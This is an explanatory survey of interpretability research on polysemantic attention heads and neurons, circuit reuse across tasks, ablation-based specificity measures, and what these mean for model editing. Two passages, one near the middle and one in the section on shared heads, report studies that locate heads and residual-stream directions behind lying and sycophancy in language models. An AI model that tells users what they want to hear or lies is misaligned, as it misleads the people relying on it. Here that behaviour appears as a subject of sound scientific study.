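A year earlier, researchers had found a head with several uses in a small transformer that had four attention layers and no MLP blocks. They first noticed it in a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions, where it acted as a previous token head at one point in the prompt and as an induction head at another. They then classified about five million of its attention patterns, one for each token in 5,000 samples of web text and code. Most often the head attended to the last few tokens. It was also often inactive, attending only to the markers at the start and end of a text. Many patterns fitted none of their categories, though some of these were clearly regular. For example, the head often attended from the indentation of one line of code to an earlier line with deeper indentation.

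They tested three of the behaviours by forcing the head into its inactive state at a single token. On prompts that called for induction, this reduced the share of correct top predictions from 93% to 25%. On the indentation prompts, the share fell from 100% to 4%. On prompts that relied on the previous token, the model still got 80% right, but the average probability it gave the right token fell from 0.87 to 0.40. Disabling the head at other tokens in the same prompts had little effect, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain these drops.

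Luger and colleagues found a similar case in a much larger model, Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier research had described one of its early heads as measuring line width. The head attends from a newline to the previous newline and uses the output of character-counting heads in the previous layer to compute the line's length. On ordinary text, the same head also attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, which the model's tokenizer splits into those two parts. It does something similar with long words, attending from "ability" back to "interpret". These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples Luger and colleagues examined.

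The three behaviours that a person sees might be a single behaviour if the head represents all the tokens involved in the same way. To test this, Luger and colleagues collected the head's query vectors (Q), key vectors (K) and outputs (O) for the token pairs where it writes most strongly. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The queries, keys and outputs each separated along the first few directions into clusters that matched the three behaviours.

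Luger and colleagues treat such clusters as a hint that a head deserves a closer look, not as a test. How much a head attends from one token to another depends on the product of a query and a key. If two groups of keys differ only along a direction that the queries never use, they appear as two clusters even though the head attends to them identically. Conversely, two real functions may differ only along low-variance directions that the plot leaves out, so the head looks like a single cloud. The plot may also omit behaviours in which the head writes weakly. A more direct test would be to find weights for three separate heads, each with one of the behaviours, and show that together they reproduce the output of the original. The team leaves this test for future work.

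The clusters also don't reveal exactly what each behaviour is. Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed sentence and found that the head strongly links the two parts of a year only up to 1986. The attention patterns had suggested that it would do so for any year from 1000 to 1999, and breaking down individual attention scores into SAE features had not revealed the limit either. The label "it joins the two halves of a year" is useful, but it is wrong for 1987 to 1999.

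### Heads that may follow one general rule

The result was less certain for another head in Claude Haiku 3.5, which previous work had found helps the model answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option and copying its label. Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the texts on which the head is most active. The head was active in many places where the model was about to repeat something from earlier in the text, including sentiment classification and dialogue between two speakers.

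In every example examined, the head's OV part copied whatever was stored at the attended token. The QK part matched features meaning roughly "this is the relevant content" with features meaning "about to produce that content", but these features differed between settings. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice questions is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. PCA did not help, because the head's activations formed one continuous cloud.

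Luger and colleagues then examined how the head's weights act on these features. They passed the "correct answer" feature through the key matrix and looked for other features that ended up close to it. The nearest ones also marked relevant content, but in different contexts. These features are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, so the head brings them together. When they did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, all the nearest features were about years. Their best guess is that the answer selection head has one general job, though they aren't fully convinced. They had looked at only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test against the rest.

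A third head attends mostly between the names of places and people. At first the pairs made little sense. The head attended from the Knicks to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from the Nets, the team he is best known for. Luger and colleagues eventually guessed that it attends to the item that does not belong. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed that all were in one country, when one was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. Random choice among the five cities would give about 20%.

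This behaviour can be traced to the head's weights. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). After subtracting the averages, Luger and colleagues found a mean similarity of −0.47 between a country's query and the keys of its own cities, and of 0.01 with the keys of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, before the head's matrices act on them, a country and its own cities have a similarity of 0.17. The head therefore turns a mildly positive similarity into a negative one, which is why they call the behaviour *same-set suppression*.

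On ordinary text, however, the rule explains only some of what the head does. Some examples are not about places, and others have no odd one out. In one passage, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambia-related features at the "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. But the median weight for the other African countries was only 0.27, so the contrast between countries can't fully explain the high original weight.

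Luger and colleagues chose these heads because they looked promising or because earlier studies had described them. The cases therefore show that different kinds of head exist in a commercial model, but not how common each kind is.

### Heads with one main job

Induction heads are strong candidates for heads with a single function. In the census of GPT-2 small, all ten top features of head 6.9 were induction features, of the form "this token comes next because it did last time". But induction heads can differ from one another. Kissane and colleagues compared two in layer 5, using random sequences in which either one token or several tokens had occurred before. They measured how much each head attended to the token that induction would copy. Head 5.1 scored below 0.3 when only one token matched and above 0.7 for longer matches, while head 5.5 scored 0.7 with a single matching token.

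They then took real passages with a longer match and changed one token so that only a single token matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. The two heads had looked redundant but respond to different evidence, although both still perform kinds of induction.

The label "induction head" can also cover heads that match similar tokens rather than identical ones, as some middle-layer heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 do. One of them attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because the two words rhyme, and copies the information that a line break comes next. Others match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". These heads copy information in the same way as ordinary induction heads and differ only in which tokens they match.

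McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) argue in detail in *Copy Suppression* that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small has one main function across the whole range of the model's training text. In the IOI circuit, this head is a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the correct name. This behaviour makes more sense on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". In the IOI sentences, the word that earlier heads copy happens to be the right answer, so lowering its score makes the prediction worse.

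Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose scores fell the most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was that same token.

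They then measured how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, by removing everything else the head does. First, they kept only its attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the contributions from all other tokens with their means. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowers the score of the attended token itself. They compared this with removing the head's direct effect entirely. Let D be the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions move from the original ones:

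effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head removed)

Restricting both the head's attention and its output preserved 76.9% of its effect overall, and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where removing the head had the largest effect. Restricting only the attention preserved 95.2%, and restricting only the output preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part lies in the head's output rather than its attention.

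Copy suppression also explains some of the redundancy in the IOI circuit. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads have no copied name to suppress, so they stop lowering the right answer's score. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the model's recovery to head 10.7 and one other negative head.

The 76.9% overstates the theory's success in one respect, because the restricted head keeps its actual attention weights and so acts with the right strength, which the theory doesn't predict. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain precisely when or how strongly the head acts. The remaining 23% may come from a second function, or from an imprecise version of copy suppression. Even so, the figure measures how much of the head's effect comes from one function, which the census didn't. A head could have several kinds of feature among its top ten and still owe three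 quarters of its effect to one of them.

### Surveys of many heads in other models

Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs on other models, but they inspected every head only in GPT-2 small. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) surveys all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on 102,400 tokens of text. It sets aside attention to "sinks", tokens that a head attends to when it has nothing to contribute, and sorts the rest of each head's attention into a list of operations. Nearly every head mixes several operations. In the median head, the most common operation accounts for less than a quarter of the remaining attention.

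This agrees with the census, but it measures where heads attend, not what they do with the information. A head with one general rule could divide its attention among many operations. For example, the answer selection head might well look mixed on this measure because relevant content can be anywhere in a text.

Researchers can also measure a head's behaviour without a list of roles. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) average how much a head attends from each kind of token to each other kind. They use these averages to predict the head's output in a given text, then measure how far the real output departs from the prediction. Heads that depart a lot must be responding to something specific in the context. Heads already known for learning from examples in the prompt ranked near the top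 by this measure, along with others that track position or content. The ranking is a good way to find heads worth studying, but it does not show how many roles each one has.

All these methods describe heads individually, so they have trouble with work that several heads share. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out that a head in a language model that seems uninterpretable may be polysemantic or part of a distributed computation. As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has since described behaviours spread over several heads in one attention layer, including attention to the previous token, which researchers usually attribute to a single head. This is evidence of distributed computation, but not necessarily of superposition.

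### Neurons in compound words and whole languages

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied neurons in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers, called sparse probes, to detect a property of the text from at most k neurons. Setting k = 1 identifies the single neuron that detects the property best.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that recognise compound words such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of either word alone. A good detector should fire on "security" after "social", but not on "social" followed by another word or on "security" after another word. For the 21 compounds they tested, they found many neurons that did this almost perfectly. On a wider sample of text, however, the same neurons also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

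A neuron's strongest activations can hide this variety. One neuron in the smallest model fires on many phrases, including "prime factors", but 16 of its 20 strongest activations in ten billion tokens were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 examples would probably call it a neuron for a piece of German spelling.

The model can still recognise "social security" by combining neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that all fire for the phrase but otherwise respond to different things. Each also fires for other phrases, so none can identify "social security" alone, but their sum separates it almost perfectly. The invented layer with six features worked in much the same way and failed only when two features were active at once. Compound words largely avoid this problem because two different two-word phrases can't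 end at the same token, which makes them unusually well suited to superposition.

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that seem to have only one role. Some are active throughout French text, others throughout Go code. Setting a French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the prediction error on French by 8% on average and barely changed it on other kinds of text. Doing the same in the largest model raised the error by only 0.2%.

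Gurnee and colleagues warn that it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron like the French neuron is monosemantic. The French neuron also fires on French names in non-French text, which might be an exception or might be part of what it detects. It could also respond to something too rare to appear in any ordinary sample.

Larger samples suggest that neurons with a single clear role are a small minority. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which OpenAI researchers produced explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 and used each explanation to predict its neuron's activity. Predicted and actual activity had a correlation of at least 0.8 for more than 1,000 neurons, but for the vast majority the explanations did not capture the neuron's behaviour. Some of those failures may reflect poor explanations rather than polysemantic neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity*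 (2026) compares 100 random neurons with 100 random SAE features in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, using another model to write and test the explanations. The features were significantly more interpretable on average. People also examined another 50 of each and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures how easily a unit's examples can be told apart from those of other units, and finds that the gap between neurons and transcoder features depends on which activations are included. With only the strongest activations, neurons score about as well as transcoder features. With examples from the whole range of activation, the neurons' scores drop noticeably more, and a neuron's weaker activations form several groups that each make sense separately. This fits what Gurnee and colleagues saw in the compound-word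 neurons. Older studies based on top examples therefore probably made neurons look simpler than they are.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) present a system that divides a neuron's activations into separate meanings, explains each one, and revises the explanations by comparing them with the neuron's real activity. These explanations predict activations better than those from methods that write one explanation in a single pass. We would expect this improvement if neurons have several roles, but a longer description would often predict better than a short one anyway.

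*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that different concepts may activate the same neuron at different strengths. In selected neurons of a Llama model, each concept produced activations in its own range, with limited overlap. In the earlier example, poetry and dice both produced an activation of 2. If dice usually produced 5 instead, a later layer could partly tell the two apart from this neuron alone. These ranges show that the information is present, but not that later layers use it.

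### What counts as unrelated

All the counts in these studies depend on someone deciding which behaviours are unrelated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes polysemantic neurons as responding to concepts that appear unrelated "from a human perspective". The model may group things differently, and behaviours that look like separate roles to a person can follow one rule that is simple for the model.

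For example, all ten of the top features for head 5.10 in the census detect a topic and raise the scores of words related to it. Krzyzanowski labelled the head polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues note that one could also call it a monosemantic "context" head. The data are consistent with either label. If many of the other mixed heads are like this one, relabelling them as monosemantic would greatly lower the 90% estimate.

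Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. It did very well on their test, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations on the full dataset. Someone who stopped at that count could have reported a polysemantic neuron, but the other activations were on section headings, and "titles and headings" is a reasonable single concept. Similarly, researchers had described negative heads as negative name movers in one task and as anti-induction heads in another, until McDougall and colleagues explained both as copy suppression.

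A general rule about what a head does is more useful if evidence could show it to be wrong, because a broad enough description fits almost any head. Copy suppression can be tested this way. It predicts which token the head will attend to and which score will fall, so McDougall and colleagues could measure how often this happens. The rule proposed for the answer selection head is harder to test because it depends on the model having marked some content as relevant, and nobody has specified in advance which content that will be.

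Comparing features inside that head relies less on human judgement, because if the head's weights bring two different features close together, the head is treating them as similar. In the line-width head, the features near the year feature had nothing to do with words or line breaks, as expected if the head is polysemantic. Related features may share neurons for a similar reason. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) finds that models build specific concepts by adding up groups of neurons, and that broader concepts often cover the effects of the narrower ones beneath them. A neuron that takes part in several narrow features might then have one role at the broader level. This account works less well for the compound-word neurons, because no obvious broader concept includes both "prime factors" and a piece of German spelling.

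## What ablation shows about circuits for different tasks

Testing whether two unrelated tasks depend on separate parts of the model requires a circuit for each task; watching one unit on ordinary text isn't enough. The researcher counts the units the two circuits share, then ablates one task's circuit and measures how well the model still performs the other task. If the circuits are separate modules, performance on the other task should hardly drop.

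### Heads that serve two tasks

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects. The prompt lists objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. They used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 Small did this task poorly, and first confirmed that the larger model also has the IOI circuit.

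The two circuits differ only in their middle step. Both begin by detecting a repeated word ("John" or "pencil") and end with mover heads. In IOI, inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name, while in Colored Objects, *content gatherer heads* steer them towards the pencil's colour by bringing information about the pencil to the last token. Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% of heads for each task and found that 25 of the 32 heads in at least one circuit (78%) belonged to both.

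Chance can't explain this much overlap. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random lists of the same lengths would share about two. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses the same comparison to identify heads that matter both for lying and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It takes the top √N of N heads for each behaviour, so that two random lists would share about one head.

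But comparing overlap with chance is a weak test, because if a few heads matter for almost everything a model does, any two circuits will share more heads than random lists would. Merullo and colleagues mention one circuit in GPT-2 small that shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit. It completes a range of years with an end year later than the start year. This contrast helps, but it is a single case from another study, and they acknowledge having no exact way to quantify overlap.

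Merullo and colleagues' better evidence comes from an intervention on GPT-2 Medium, which answers only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Its inhibition heads are active on these questions but spread their signal over all the colours. The researchers forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes. Some of this gain is unsurprising, since making a negative mover attend to wrong answers is bound to help. But changing only the inhibition heads still raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit predicts. This shows that the same heads interact in the same way on both tasks, which a count of shared heads can't show. It doesn't show that the model could repair itself, because the researchers had to supply the right answer.

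Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer of about 58 million parameters on ten closely related string-editing tasks, such as copying a string of symbols, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. They then searched for a circuit for each task. Their units were single coordinates of the outputs of attention and MLP blocks, which are finer than components but are not neurons in the sense used here. Several circuits also worked on other tasks. For example, the circuit for repeating a string could also copy one. Combining the units of two circuits produced subnetworks that performed operations neither circuit covered alone.

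These results suggest that a model can build complex abilities from reusable parts. They provide little evidence about unrelated tasks, because every operation in the set resembles the others by design.

### Six tasks and five models

Li and Subramani chose tasks that mostly have nothing to do with each other:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
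- IOI
- CopyColors, a multiple-choice task in which the model reads about coloured objects and picks the letter of the right colour
- school science questions from the easy part of a benchmark called ARC
- questions from its harder part, ARC Challenge

They tested two versions of Gemma 2, two of Llama 3.2, and Qwen3, each with two to four billion parameters. To find circuits, they used two of the attribution methods described earlier, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP). For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10% as the circuit for that example. They did this once with components as units and once with neurons.

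A task's circuit then consists of every unit that appears in at least a share P of its per-example circuits. Writing S_P for this set and Cᵢ for the circuit of example i, the measure of consistency is

Reuse@P = average over i of |S_P ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Suppose three examples have the circuits {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 5}. At P = 50%, the task's circuit is {1, 2}, which covers two thirds of each example's circuit, so Reuse@50% is 0.67. A score near zero means the examples share hardly any units. The results below use P = 50% unless stated otherwise.

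Ablating any large set of units damages a model, whether or not the set has anything to do with the task. Li and Subramani therefore compared each circuit with a control, a random set of the same size drawn from outside the circuit, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. They call the difference necessity:

necessity = [ accuracy with control ablated − accuracy with circuit ablated ] / accuracy of the full model

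If the full model scores 90%, ablating the control leaves 80% and ablating the circuit leaves 35%, the necessity is 0.5.

To find out whether a circuit belongs to its own task, they ablated it and measured all six tasks on new examples. For task A, the specificity gap is

gap(A) = drop in A when A's own circuit is ablated − mean drop in A when another task's circuit is ablated

Suppose a model's accuracy on addition falls by 60 points when the addition circuit is ablated and by an average of 58 points when another task's circuit is ablated. The gap is only 2 points, so the addition circuit is hardly specific to addition. The Jaccard index measures how similar two circuits are by dividing the number of units in both by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no units. The 78% overlap between the IOI and Colored Objects circuits is the same kind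 of ratio.

### Consistent components, specific neurons

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Reuse@50% | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| The same gap with mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Component circuits recur across examples of a task but are barely specific to it. Under EAP-IG, removing the circuit for science questions reduces a model's accuracy on addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition. With neuron circuits, removing a task's own neurons reduces accuracy on that task far more than removing another task's neurons, but few neurons recur from one example to the next. When the threshold P rises to 85%, neuron reuse is effectively zero, while component reuse under EAP-IG still averages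 60.8%.

The overlap between circuits follows the same pattern. Component circuits for two different tasks have an average Jaccard index of 0.56 under EAP-IG and about 0.38 under RelP. For neuron circuits, the index is near zero for almost every pair of tasks except ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, which come from the same benchmark.

Neuron circuits for different tasks are much more separate than component circuits, but they are not independent modules. In the smaller base model, Gemma-2-2B, removing the neuron circuit for addition eliminates all the model's accuracy on addition. The multiple-choice tasks lose 55–72% of their accuracy when their own neurons are removed, but they also lose 26–31% when another task's neurons are removed.

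The low reuse also limits what a neuron circuit describes. The task's circuit contains only neurons that recur in at least half the examples, and these make up about 4% of the neurons that attribution selects for a typical example. The specificity gap applies to this small common part, and nobody has shown that the other 96% are specific to one task.

High reuse of components across a task's examples is weak evidence that a circuit implements the task. Li and Subramani also tracked a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training. Component reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, then fell. For most of training, the model performed near chance on addition, CopyColors and the science questions, so the same components recurred across examples of tasks it couldn't do.

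### Where the pattern breaks

Addition fits the idea of a separate circuit better than the other tasks do. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani divided the two component circuits into the part both shared and the parts only one had, this time requiring a component to appear for every example. Removing the shared part usually did the most damage. For every task except addition, removing the components exclusive to it hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition but 25% on the other tasks.

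Surprisingly, removing the neuron circuit for IOI leaves accuracy unchanged, probably because the circuit includes only components that recur in half the examples. A mover head can copy any name, so the same head matters whether the answer is Mary or Matthew. But a neuron that responds mainly to "Mary" matters only in sentences about Mary, so this rule will exclude it. The remaining neurons would be those that respond to the fixed wording of the sentences.

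The results for learned features support this explanation. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani removed the 256 SAE features that recurred across IOI examples, and the model still got every answer right. When they instead removed the top features for each sentence separately, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the template, while the features that pick out the name change with the sentence. If so, the mechanism may handle different names through different units, with no fixed set of small units to find. Low reuse would then not mean that a circuit of small units has missed the mechanism.

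Circuits for Boolean logic have almost no necessity at either level of detail. Several models do this two-way task only slightly better than guessing, so they have little ability for ablation to remove.

### Learned features resemble neurons

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma-2-2B with SAE features as the units, using published SAEs trained on the residual stream after each layer. One might expect features to combine the advantages of components and neurons, because each feature is supposed to represent one concept and activate on any example involving it.

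Features behaved much like neurons. Their mean reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model, and most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Component reuse was at least 91% on every task. On average, a task lost 28.3% more of its original accuracy when its own features were removed than when another task's were. This difference was 29.7% for neurons and slightly negative for components.

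SAEs four times as large gave the same reuse for IOI and CopyColors and slightly less for addition, though still more than neurons gave. The comparison matters because a finer dictionary might split one concept across several features and so reduce reuse.

On the task prompts, these SAEs leave between 6% and 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. The experiment held this unexplained part fixed when it removed features, so any information in it survived the ablation. The experiment covers only one model and one family of SAEs, and Li and Subramani describe the evidence as preliminary. Still, it counts against the hope that replacing neurons with features will by itself produce circuits that are both consistent and specific.

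### How much of the overlap comes from MLP blocks

The component circuits contain a surprising number of MLP blocks. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 MLP blocks and 672 attention heads, so MLP blocks make up 4% of its components but as much as 41% of a circuit. The EAP-IG circuit for addition includes all 28. In the two Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits are almost entirely MLP blocks (93.5% and 98.5%).

This makes overlap in Gemma almost unavoidable. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the top 10% of its components comes to 24. Two circuits that each contained 24 MLP blocks would have to share at least 22 of them, a Jaccard index of 0.85 or more, even if the blocks were chosen at random. Li and Subramani found identical Gemma circuits for IOI and Boolean logic, but an overlap of that size is little evidence about the two tasks.

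A circuit that contains every MLP block also complicates the control, because it leaves none for the random set, so the two can't have the same mix of parts. Ablating the random set then removes less of the model than ablating the circuit does, which would inflate necessity. RelP selects fewer MLP blocks in most cases, and its component circuits have a mean necessity of only 0.11. The higher figure under EAP-IG may partly reflect better circuits, but some of it is probably due to this mismatch.

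A related weakness of the comparison between components and neurons is that it mixes the effect of choosing smaller units with the effect of removing less of the model. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 MLP blocks of 8,192 neurons each, and removing all of them is bound to damage every task, which pushes the specificity gap towards zero. Removing a neuron circuit takes out far less of the model, about 1% of the neurons on average in Gemma-2-2B. Circuit size does affect specificity. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons for each example instead of the top 10%, the gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG. When they kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit became specific in most models.

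### Three explanations for shared components

Li and Subramani offer three explanations for the overlap, which have different implications for heads and MLP blocks as units.

Superposition could explain why circuits for different tasks share blocks, since it would force tasks that rely on different features to share the block that holds them. But the overlap could also occur without superposition. In a block with thousands of neurons, addition and science questions could use separate neurons, and the block would still appear in both circuits. The near absence of shared neurons fits this simpler explanation but doesn't establish it, because the neuron circuits leave out most of the neurons that matter on any single example.

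Another explanation is that every task needs some general-purpose components. Adding numbers and answering questions both require a model to turn tokens into useful internal representations and keep track of position. Li and Subramani looked for such components in Llama-3.2-3B, where the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 17 components, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are heads.

One of the heads is an attention sink, spending 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text. Another spends 74% on the body of the prompt, where it attends to what each task is about: the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic, and the names in IOI. The third divides its attention between the starting marker and the prompt, where it attends most to the answer labels of multiple-choice questions. These attention patterns are compatible with general roles, but they cover only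 16 prompts per task and don't show what the heads write to the residual stream. Li and Subramani leave the 14 MLP blocks, which make up most of the shared circuit, for future work.

The remaining explanation is that models reuse an algorithm because doing so is efficient and helps them generalise. Merullo and colleagues argue this for IOI and Colored Objects. The head that attends to digits, truth values and names may be a simple example, if it fetches the relevant content whatever the task. It would then be monosemantic under a broad description, like the answer selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5.

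Addition and a question about photosynthesis less obviously share an algorithm. Li and Subramani object that earlier studies of reuse took shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without ruling out that every task needs those components. The objection is fair against the 78% figure alone but weaker against the repair experiment, because a general need for the same components wouldn't explain why redirecting the inhibition heads changed the mover heads as expected from the IOI circuit.

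These explanations can each be true of different components in the same model. But overlap alone doesn't show that a head is polysemantic, because a shared head may do the same job in every task, like the head that records the preceding token. To show that a shared head is polysemantic, a researcher has to find out what it does in each task and argue that these jobs are different, as Luger and colleagues did for the line-width head.

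### Shared heads with separate representations

A study of sycophancy shows that a list of heads can miss a distinction that the model represents clearly. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 social situations and prompted it to respond as a person who agrees to keep harmony, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. Another model, asked to identify the type of persona from the answers, was right only 57.8% of the time. But a linear classifier reading the residual stream identified the type perfectly from layer 14 onwards. When the prompt contained no persona and only the situation suggested the reason for agreeing, such classifiers still reached 96.7% accuracy.

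The attention heads were less clearly divided by mode. Jain and colleagues ablated each of 96 heads in six layers and called a head selective if removing it disturbed one mode at least 1.5 times as much as the average of the other two. They found 26 heads selective for the harmony mode and none for the others. The paper's abstract refers to "distinct attention circuitry", but the ablations support the description in its detailed findings of a largely shared set of heads.

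Even 26 may overstate the number of dedicated heads. Ablating each of the six layer 22 heads for which the paper lists results disturbed the harmony mode most. That mode may be the easiest to disturb, in which case many heads would look selective for it without being specialized for it. Removing the ten most important heads together also had only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of removing the layer's whole output.

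Because a head can write in many directions, the same heads can contribute to all three modes while later layers still distinguish the modes. Jain and colleagues found that adding a few directions to the residual stream of a neutral run reproduced most of the approval-seeking behaviour. But removing them from a real approval-seeking run had little effect, so the model doesn't depend on them alone. The directions describe the difference between the modes better than any list of heads does, but they don't fully explain how the model produces that difference.

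The ablation results also did not match the attention patterns. Removing the head whose attention shifted most between the neutral persona and the sycophantic ones made almost no difference. Another head, whose attention looked unremarkable, was the most specific to sycophancy of those tested.

### When the method matters more than the task

Different methods can find different circuits for the same task, though researchers usually speak of "the circuit" for a task as if there were only one. Li and Subramani compared the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP produced for the same task in the same model, and found an average Jaccard index of 0.23 at the component level. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an index of 0.56. In this comparison, a circuit's components therefore depended more on the method than on the task.

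If several sets of components can do a task, two methods may disagree because each has found a different valid set. But the methods also have biases, such as EAP-IG's tendency to select MLP blocks, and a bias that applies to every task will make the circuits for all tasks look alike. The 0.56 figure is therefore partly a result of using EAP-IG.

The method affects whether component circuits count as specific. For the two Gemma models, the component gaps were 0.4 and 1.1 points under EAP-IG but 13.1 and 13.7 under RelP. For the Llama and Qwen models, both methods gave gaps close to zero. In the base Gemma model, RelP found a gap of 13.1 points for components and 17.9 for neurons, so the clear contrast in the averages nearly disappears there. Averaged over all five models, neurons are more specific under both methods, but the evidence that components are not specific comes more from some models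 than from others.

Lists of heads can also exaggerate the differences between circuits. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies heads that lead a model to reuse material from its prompt. Separate searches on tasks about different relations between words returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly contained a common core whose effect carried over from one kind of relation to another. The paper concludes that the heads found for each relation are not functionally isolated. Redundancy can produce such differences between lists, because two searches may pick different heads when several can do the same job. Two circuits may therefore share a mechanism even if they have few heads in common, and circuits that share many heads may use them for different purposes.

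### Consequences for editing models

Some methods for correcting a model change a particular weight matrix to alter one stored fact. If the MLP block that contains the matrix also supports addition and logic, the change could damage those abilities too. Li and Subramani raise this concern and note that it fits earlier findings that editing methods can have unintended effects on other facts, and that locating a fact through causal experiments doesn't reliably show where to edit it.

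Their experiments don't measure the side effects of an edit, though, and an edit can be much narrower than an ablation. Ablating a block removes everything it writes, whereas a small change to one of its matrices can be designed to act only when the input has a large component along a chosen direction. Inputs for addition may have almost no component along that direction, so an edit to a shared block can damage addition but won't necessarily do so. A component's place in the circuit for a fact doesn't show that it is safe to change, so an editor has to test unrelated tasks afterwards.

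Neuron circuits look like better targets for editing, since removing one harms its own task more than others. But they leave out units that matter on particular examples. In IOI, for example, deleting the recurring neurons would not have changed the model's answers. Li and Subramani expect their results to apply less directly to interventions that change a direction in the model's activations, because these don't target whole heads or blocks.

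## Circuits built from edges and from directions inside a head

When two tasks share a head, a researcher can describe their circuits by edges (the connections between components) instead of by nodes (the components themselves). The head may receive the input for each task from a different earlier component and send each result to a different later one. A list of edges can then separate the head's two roles, which a list of nodes merges because the head appears in it only once.

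### Two tasks that share a head but no edge

Suppose heads A and B feed head H, H feeds heads C and D, and C and D write to the output. The two tasks are closing brackets and naming a country's capital.

| | Brackets | Capitals | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | A, H, C | B, H, D | H |
| Edges | A→H, H→C, C→output | B→H, H→D, D→output | none |

Ablating head H destroys both abilities. Corrupting only the input H receives from A breaks the bracket task but doesn't affect the capitals task, at least if the tasks need H at different tokens and so don't share its attention weights.

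The separate edges don't show that H has two jobs, because a head that does the same job for both tasks could also have separate edges.

Edges can also be polysemantic. If C needs both of H's results, the edge H→C belongs to both circuits, and the vector it carries may contain one result along direction u and the other along direction v. An edge between two MLP blocks can merge far more results, since in GPT-2 small it connects 3,072 neurons to 3,072 others. Senthil Kumar (2026) notes in *Circuit Condensation* that a count of edges leaves out the computation inside the components they connect.

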